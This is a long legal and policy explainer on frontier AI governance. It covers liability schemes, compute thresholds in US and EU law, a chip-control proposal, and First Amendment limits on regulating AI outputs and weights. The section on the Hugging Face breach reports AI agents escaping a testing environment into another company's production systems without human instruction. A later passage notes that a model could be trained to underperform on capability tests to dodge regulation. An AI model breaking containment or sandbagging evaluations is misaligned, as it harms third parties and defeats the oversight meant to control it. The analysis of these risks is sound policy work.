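A rival proposal, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), addresses the limit on what one company can pay. Under "shared residual liability", the leading AI companies would together cover part of the catastrophic losses that one of them caused but could not pay for. Five companies able to pay $200 billion each could cover the $800 billion award in the drug-trial example. Each would also have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety research, one of the public goods that Weil's scheme does not provide. But a careful company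 would have to pay for harm caused by a reckless one, which it may have little power to stop.

The government could instead cover the uninsurable losses itself and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Developers would then pay a predictable amount in advance rather than face an enormous and uncertain bill after an accident. Officials would still need to estimate N to set the fee.

### The Hugging Face breach

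In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), discusses this breach and similar ones by Anthropic's models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of OpenAI agents involved at 700. The breach resembles the near miss Weil had in mind, so it is a useful test of each rule.

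A negligence claim would have some advantages. Hugging Face could point to a more secure testing environment as a specific precaution OpenAI could have taken, and a break-in is a foreseeable result of testing a system's ability to hack. Under Ramakrishnan's reform, a jury could infer carelessness from the breach itself. But if Hugging Face's losses were mainly the costs of investigating and repairing its systems, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to prevent purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help here too, because a person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime.

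Products liability is a poor fit because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would remove the need to prove carelessness, but the existing doctrine concerns activities that threaten physical harm. A judge might therefore apply it if persuaded that the agents could have gone on to attack a power grid, but probably would not if the danger of the tests seemed to be data theft.

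The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offers another route, since it allows civil claims as well as prosecutions. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that the break-in would have been a crime if a person had knowingly done it. The law is less clear when an AI agent broke in and no human at the company intended it to. A separate proposal would place legal duties on agents themselves.

California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defense, as Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*. Yao focuses on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the user who gave an agent its task. That division is easy in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

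Under Weil's proposal, the court would also ask how much worse the breach could have been. Better containment might have prevented it and made a more dangerous escape less likely, so EP could be high. OpenAI could reply that its agents were pursuing a narrow goal and posed almost no risk of extinction. Weil answers that a developer would have to show it had good reason to be confident of this beforehand. If a court put the chance of extinction at only 1 in 100 million, N would still be $800 million, probably far more than the breach cost Hugging Face.

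This happens only if the victim sues and the case reaches a verdict. Hugging Face might prefer to settle privately, in which case no jury would estimate N. State officials may not receive a full account either. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but LawAI thinks the breach probably fell below the reporting threshold, which generally involves death, injury or a materially increased catastrophic risk. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios.

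### Bills and lawsuits

LawAI now has a research program on liability and insurance. Its *Research* catalogue lists *AI Governance Under Political Constraints: The Case for Ex Post Liability* (September 2026) and *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short.* (October 2026). "Ex post" liability applies after harm has occurred, unlike regulation that tries to prevent it.

Legislators have introduced at least one bill based on strict liability. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 (2025) would have made AI developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using their systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has since drafted a model bill, which no legislator had introduced when the institute published it in July 2026. It would treat frontier AI like an abnormally dangerous activity, and victims of catastrophic harm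 would not need to prove fault or a defect. The institute's lawyers also want to let state attorneys general enforce the rule and to void contract terms that pass a developer's liability on to its customers. A companion draft from the institute would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered it substantially and unforeseeably.

Politicians have so far shown more interest in products liability. According to the National Law Review, the AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. California has passed a law that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. From December 2026, an EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software. These laws would help victims of ordinary accidents,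 but none would make developers pay for catastrophes that did not happen.

Most of the lawsuits also concern individual users. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot had harmed a teenager, and the parties settled that case and four related ones in January 2026. By August 2026, OpenAI faced about a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance. Some of the lawsuits also raise the question of whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. These cases will test duty, defect and causation for AI, but settlements set no precedent, and the facts are very different from those of an engineered pandemic.

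Opponents of wider liability argue that innovation depends on limiting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell towers and social media among the technologies that American law has shielded. However, federal law requires launch companies to carry insurance for damage to third parties, which weakens the rocket example. Vaccine makers also have to satisfy a regulator before they sell anything, so they still face safety rules despite their protection from lawsuits. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) warned that a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation would leave neither regulators nor courts holding developers to account.

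## Compute as a legal trigger

Ramakrishnan wants regulators to check developers' work in advance, but they would first have to know which models to check among those that companies, universities and hobbyists build. LawAI's researchers favor starting with the amount of computation used to train each model.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law journal article from LawAI, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is more like the car's speed.

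A developer can use the compute threshold to easily work out, before training starts, whether it will have to report to the government, test its model or notify officials of accidents, but the threshold does not show whether the model is safe.

### Why researchers chose compute

Developers make AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, so governments struggle to control them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a better place to intervene. O'Keefe of LawAI was one of the main authors, along with researchers from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

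Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. It is excludable because suppliers can withhold chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because developers and cloud companies can measure and report its use. The supply chain is also so concentrated that a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms to control it.

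Sastry and colleagues write that a government could use these properties to find out who is building advanced AI, steer chips towards projects it favors, or enforce rules, for example by limiting how many chips a developer can link together. A reporting threshold serves mainly the first purpose and is among the mildest of these measures. The authors disagreed about which stronger measures would be desirable. They warn that careless controls could expose private information or concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

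### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

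A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 63% of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 6% of California's 10^26. With the same training data, the model would reach the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion. The developer chooses the parameter count and the amount of training data while planning the training run, so it can usually tell in advance which laws will apply.

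A regulator can check a developer's reported compute against the hardware used. A developer that rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 30 days performs slightly over 10^25 FLOP. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so the regulator would not have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then refine the model, and the laws differ on how much of this later work to count. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes but does not mention synthetic data. Even if the two thresholds were the same, a developer near them could be above the threshold in one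 place and below it in the other.

### Why LawAI treats the threshold as a first filter

Capability tests are hard to use as a legal trigger, although Pistillo and colleagues agree that capabilities correspond more closely to risk than compute does. A developer can measure capabilities reliably only after it has paid to train the model. Evaluators do not share a standard set of tests, and an expert's failure to make a model do something dangerous does not prove that the model can't do it. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a test to avoid regulation.

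They therefore recommend using compute to choose which models to test. Regulators should be able to update the threshold, and the law should require them to review it at fixed intervals. There could also be several thresholds, with heavier duties at higher levels. Because later refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, the article suggests leaving a safety buffer by setting the threshold some way below the level that worries the regulator.

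Another LawAI paper, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, explains why laws should not rely too heavily on a compute threshold. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Rules built on layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose, partly because companies start managing what is measured. LawAI elsewhere calls this "governance misspecification".

The paper also discusses defining frontier models by how well regulators understand them. A model would leave the category once regulators knew enough about it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act similarly treats any chemical missing from an official list as new. This definition fits the worry about unknown dangers better than a compute threshold does, but someone would still have to decide when a model was understood well enough.

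Even if no law sets a compute threshold, Pistillo and colleagues think a judge in a negligence case might treat heavy use of compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen serious harm. That would help the injured patients in Weil's drug-trial example only a little, since they would still have to name a precaution the developer failed to take.

### Thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a small specialized model could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

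The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, and can use an official code of practice to show that it has done so. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

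The May 2024 version of California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. The second criterion would have covered later models that reached the same ability with less compute. The final version dropped it and covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost requirement would have excluded more models as chips became cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

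| Measure | Compute trigger | Additional test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None for the interim reporting duty | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Commission may designate models below it | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Enacted |
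| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. Revenue now determines which frontier developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the Act also requires disclosures to the state and reports of safety incidents. One difference from California is that the New York Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright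 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

LawAI took part in the debate that preceded SB 53. In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo sent comments on scope and definitions to the experts advising the state (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). The legislature later endorsed those experts' principles in the statute. Under the statute, officials who review its definitions should also prefer ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, two of the main advantages that LawAI had claimed for compute in its article. This may reflect LawAI's influence, but many other people were making the same points by then.

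### What SB 53 requires

California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

The duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

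Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk
- refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers

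Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, and secure their models against theft. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Their reports on new models must summarize their risk assessments. They also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using models inside the company. These summaries matter because a dangerous system may never go on sale.

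The law prescribes no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. But large developers must follow their own frameworks, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it can apply to. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not face this penalty. Alston & Bird raises the possibility that companies could challenge the disclosure duties as compelled speech.

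### Who can change the number

A new president can immediately revoke a threshold set by executive order, as happened with Biden's. A threshold in a statute is more durable but harder to correct. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, they take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than ordinary EU legislation.

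US export controls on supercomputers show how legal thresholds can stop working when they are updated too late. In the 1990s, the government defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limit, so officials repeatedly had to raise it. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls did little for several years.

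A federal agency could respond faster than Congress, but it must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review can add several more months. Agencies may skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule restricting sales of AI chips to China took effect. Congress could also write a faster procedure into the statute, such as letting an agency change the threshold first and take comments afterwards.

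Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it less secure to leave a definition to an agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this with a dispute over small electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to regulate them without making clear how powerful a "small" motor could be. The department set an upper limit of three horsepower, manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what such a term means. If Congress wrote "frontier model" into a statute without expressly letting an agency define it, a developer could bring a similar challenge.

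Even express permission may be too narrow. Suppose Congress authorizes the Commerce Department to define frontier models, and the department uses a compute threshold for ten years. Developers discover how to build very capable models with little compute, so the department switches to a test of capabilities. A court could hold, under the major questions doctrine, that Congress had not clearly authorized such an important change. The nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power, is a smaller obstacle for now. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935, though some justices want to strengthen it.

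A standards body could take on the less political task of defining how to measure and report training compute, for which there is no industry standard. Engineers are better placed than legislators to decide what counts as an operation and which training runs to include. Their definitions would bind developers only if a statute or agency rule adopted them.

### Objections and replies

Compute becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute would. Four such periods passed between October 2023, when Biden issued his order, and October 2026. If that rate held, a developer could now match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using about 6 × 10^24. That is roughly the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter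 example and is below even the EU's threshold.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models over time. In 2017, only two models had been trained with more than 10^23 operations, but by 2024 more than 200 had. Raising the threshold would exempt developers of ordinary models, but it would also miss more models that are capable despite using less compute. Some researchers would adjust the threshold for algorithmic progress, as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

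Distillation makes the problem worse, because a small model trained on a large model's answers can acquire much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU counts the operations needed to generate the answers, but apparently not those that trained the large model. Under SB 53, a distilled model below 10^26 operations would probably not be a frontier model, even if a large frontier developer made it, so the company could release it without a transparency report.

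A model can also improve without further training if it spends longer reasoning about each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this undermines laws that treat the scale of pretraining as the main bottleneck. California's definition partly meets the objection because it counts the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason, but it doesn't count operations performed after release. A customer who pays for a thousand attempts at a problem may get a more dangerous answer from a model whose training total has not changed.

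Developers might also misreport their compute, most likely through creative accounting, such as splitting a training run between companies or leaving out a stage. Cloud billing records would expose crude lies but would not settle an honest dispute about which runs contributed to the final model.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. There is some evidence of sudden changes in ability. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. But critics attribute many such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Nor could a legislator use a jump in arithmetic to predict how much compute would produce a jump in the ability to design weapons. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) also disputes that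 more training compute necessarily means more risk, though Cohere develops AI models and has a commercial interest in the answer.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that thresholds should only select models for evaluation, and that the evaluations should decide what a developer may release. This answers the complaint that some large models are harmless well, since an unnecessary evaluation is a relatively small burden. It is a weaker answer to the problem of efficient models, because a model below the threshold is never evaluated. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps if the Commission learns about them in time.

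The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating their models one by one. American law already regulates finance and insurance this way, and risky products change quickly in those industries too. A company-wide duty would cover distilled models and run-time reasoning without a new definition for each technique, but it would miss a small company that builds something dangerous.

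SB 53 and the RAISE Act borrow from this approach, but their revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it narrows the law and cannot cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure of a young company that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing, and both laws would give such a company only the lighter duties. But algorithmic progress is much less likely to make a revenue test obsolete than a compute test, because it reduces the compute needed to train a capable model without reducing the developer's revenue.

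### Chips for Peace

The same chips could give governments power over each other. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, who contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. The paper's name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to international rules on nuclear technology.

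Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise gain little, and stopping non-members from undercutting the rules. Compute would again be the first filter, because monitoring the largest users of cloud computing would show members which developers to examine. Tests would then exclude models without dangerous capabilities.

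An international body would set standards, and each country would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software, while one that complied might receive subsidized access to AI models, technical help or cash. O'Keefe warns against sharing assets that a country could keep after leaving. For example, a country given a large data center could take the chips and then abandon the safety rules.

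A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would similarly bar chip imports by countries without internationally certified regulation. Both proposals depend on consistent American policy, which has been hard to sustain. Shortly before a US rule dividing countries into three groups for chip exports was due to take effect in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the Trump administration was planning to repeal it.

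O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, and that nobody yet knows how to verify their use at an acceptable cost. Governments may also be less willing to restrain their own military projects than to restrain private companies. China is trying to build an independent chip industry, and if it succeeds, a country expelled from the agreement could buy chips there.

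## First Amendment limits on regulating frontier AI

The First Amendment bars governments in the United States from abridging the freedom of speech. AI models produce text and images, developers publish some models as files that anyone can copy, and laws such as SB 53 require companies to write about their own risks. A developer could therefore argue that almost any safety law interferes with speech. If a court agreed and the law then failed the constitutional test, the state could no longer enforce it. In 2023, the Legal Priorities Project listed the First Amendment among the areas where its research might have some influence.

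A judge may also suspend a law while the lawsuit against it continues, by issuing a preliminary injunction, if the challenger is likely to win and meets some further conditions. The main rulings on disclosure laws were made at this preliminary stage, so they are predictions about who will win and not final judgments.

### How a court would decide

Suppose a state forbids developers to release any model that will tell users how to make the nerve agent VX. A judge would first ask whether the law regulates speech. Words and pictures usually count as speech. Conduct also counts if someone intends it to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand that message, as when a protester burns a flag.

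The judge would then ask whose speech it is, because not every speaker has First Amendment rights. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no such rights, even if affiliated with an American organization.

If a speaker has First Amendment rights, it matters whether a law restricting their speech depends on what they say. A ban on punk rock is content-based, but a noise limit that applies equally to all music is not. A law restricting AI answers that explain how to make the nerve agent VX is content-based if those answers are protected speech, since officials have to read an answer to know whether it contains the instructions.

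The result determines which test the law has to pass:

- Strict scrutiny applies to content-based restrictions on protected speech. The government must have a compelling interest, and the law must be narrowly tailored to it. Some laws survive, but many do not.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech only incidentally. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden speech more than it has to. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive option available.
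- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to some compelled disclosures. A state may usually require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the duty is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

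### Salib's argument that nobody is speaking

Peter Salib of the Center for Law and AI Risk thinks the VX law should never face strict scrutiny. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that when a model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating.

He starts by observing that developers do not write the numbers that determine a model's answers and cannot read them well enough to predict what the model will say. A regulator therefore has to test what a trained model produces and attach legal consequences to the results, rather than require safe code. The rule also needs a margin for error, because users quickly find prompts that get around safety training. A model that readily explains how to make tear gas or rat poison might explain how to make the nerve agent VX if someone asked more cleverly, so regulators may also need to act on answers about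 the less dangerous chemicals.

Strict scrutiny would put that margin at risk. Salib thinks a law limited to the worst outputs, such as instructions for making VX, might survive, but one that also covered rat poison would restrict more than necessary. He cites *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), in which the Supreme Court kept an online pornography law suspended because filtering software might have protected children less restrictively. *Brandenburg* would be even harder to satisfy, because developers do not intend their models to help poisoners and a safety law has to work long before an attack is imminent.

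Salib considers four possible speakers and rejects each one:

- The developer. The Supreme Court protects video games because their designers use them to communicate ideas. A chatbot's designers want it to be able to say almost anything, including things they know nothing about or would reject. Salib compares them to parents, whose children's words are not their own.
- The user. People ask a chatbot questions because they want something other than their own thoughts.
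- The model. First Amendment rights currently belong only to humans within the legal or territorial jurisdiction of the United States.
- The company. Its speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company has no speech to protect.

Outputs would still have some protection, because people have a right to listen even to speakers who have no rights, and because a chatbot is a useful tool for writing and editing. Salib thinks courts should review laws on outputs under intermediate scrutiny or more lenient tests, as they do for other restrictions on listening or on tools for speech. Legislators would then have considerable but not unlimited freedom to write safety rules.

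Other scholars argue against First Amendment protection for different reasons, and a survey in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, compares their arguments. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that words are speech only if the speaker knows what the words are when saying them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, their argument covers every algorithm trained with a technique called gradient descent. This makes it much broader than Salib's argument, because many recommendation and translation systems are trained the same way.

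### The case for protecting outputs

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to think the First Amendment protects what generative AI produces. They agree with Salib that current AI programs have no rights of their own. But they think the developers' rights may protect the output, and that users' rights to listen and to speak with the program's help probably matter more. The article closed a symposium on AI and speech, and a post on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints its introduction.

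Volokh answered Salib in a 2024 article for Lawfare. He argues that an AI company sets an editorial direction by selecting training data and fine-tuning its models, as a newspaper publisher does by hiring reporters and creating procedures, and he sees no reason to treat the two differently. He accepts that a program will produce things its makers never contemplated. Protection would not be absolute, since defamation and the other established exceptions would still apply.

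*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for the developers' side of this argument. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate users' posts. The Supreme Court vacated both rulings under review because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications, and it did not finally decide whether either law was valid. But the majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. Barthold thinks the same principle protects a developer's choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails.

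The majority in *Moody* did not discuss chatbots, and it expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves moderation to an AI tool. Barthold is predicting how courts will extend the case.

His argument also works better against some laws than others. A developer that trains its model to be neutral about abortion has made an editorial choice, and a law requiring the model to take a side would override that choice. The VX law forbids something the developer is probably also trying to prevent, so it does not interfere with any message the developer wants to send.

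Salib is less convincing when he says that developers can't use a model to express their own views. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington decided a case about the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model Claude. The court found that Anthropic was able to enforce its contractual restrictions through training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A developer with that much control over what a model refuses to do might also be able to give it a recognizable editorial line. Salib could reply that when a model refuses to help with weapons, the user learns very little about what anyone at the company thinks.

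The argument from users' rights is harder for Salib to answer, because he accepts that those rights exist. The dispute is over how strongly they protect someone who wants to hear from a speaker without rights, and the Supreme Court has ruled both ways. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), it let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak, although it acknowledged their right to hear him. *Lamont* seems the closer comparison for a chatbot, because it was about reading, while *Mandel* was about immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government.

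A weaker right would also help officials who want to control what chatbots say about politics. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which takes a view close to Salib's, agrees that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. Such a law would fail even intermediate scrutiny because its purpose would be to suppress expression. A subtler law would be harder to stop. A legislature could ban "deceptive" answers about elections, say it wanted to prevent fraud, and let an official decide what was deceptive.

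*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over a teenager's death, came close to testing these arguments. In May 2025, ruling on the company's motion to dismiss, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the question open, though some commentary treats her decision as a ruling that AI output is not speech. She also let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

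Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, suggests that courts decide case by case whether the First Amendment protects AI output, based on how much of the training data humans created and how far the user's prompt shaped the result. He thinks the link between humans and the output is still strong enough to protect current chatbots. This approach would let the law adapt as AI systems become more independent, but developers and legislators would struggle to know in advance whether a rule was valid.

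### Model weights and the encryption cases

A ban on publishing a model's weights raises a separate issue, because the weights are a file of numbers and might not be speech even if the model's answers are. Opponents of such bans often rely on litigation from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the program and the paper describing it.

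Bernstein won in the trial court. The judge compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to mathematical or musical notation. The judge also thought the First Amendment covered object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with Bernstein about source code but said it was not ruling on object code. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they ruled.

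*Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although other judges have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

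Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases do not help someone who wants to publish weights. A programmer can understand an idea by reading a few lines of source code, but even an expert can't do this with a model's weights, which are billions of numbers used mainly to control a computer. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, nearly everything would be speech.

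Rozenshtein considers the objection that model weights are a kind of scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed version of what the model learned from. He answers that people mostly use weights to run the model, not to learn about the world. This is true of most users, but researchers who study how models work analyze the weights themselves. In 2024, a group of civil-society organizations and academics led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned the government that export controls on weights could hinder scientific dialogue. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from the same consultation, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models.

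He allows for two exceptions. A ban could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as a state could not ban the sale of a video game because nobody reads its object code. He thinks this will seldom matter, because most people use models through the cloud. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, but the government would probably win under intermediate scrutiny.

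### Disclosure laws in court

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. People at the company write the framework, so it is clearly the company's speech, and the arguments about machine speech do not affect disclosure laws like this one. Because the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak, whether such a law survives a challenge depends mostly on whether the lenient *Zauderer* test applies.

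*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) is the main Supreme Court case for developers. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to state that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court held that the centers were likely to win their challenges to both requirements. *Zauderer* did not cover the first notice because it described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The second notice was unduly burdensome even if *Zauderer* applied, since a two-word billboard would have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

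In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and refused to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports on these categories probably compelled non-commercial speech and would fail strict scrutiny. As Gazetteer SF reported, the judges objected that a company would have to describe its practices in the state's language and implicitly take a position on how to moderate controversial material.

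The first major test of an AI transparency law is *X.AI v. Bonta*. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must include the data's general sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets without compensation.

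In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) thought xAI faced significant hurdles. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries of their training data, and OpenAI's was particularly general. xAI suggested that the subject was controversial because legislators were partly worried about bias, but the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias. Sokhansanj took more seriously xAI's request that courts limit *Zauderer* to preventing deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. That limit would cast doubt on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

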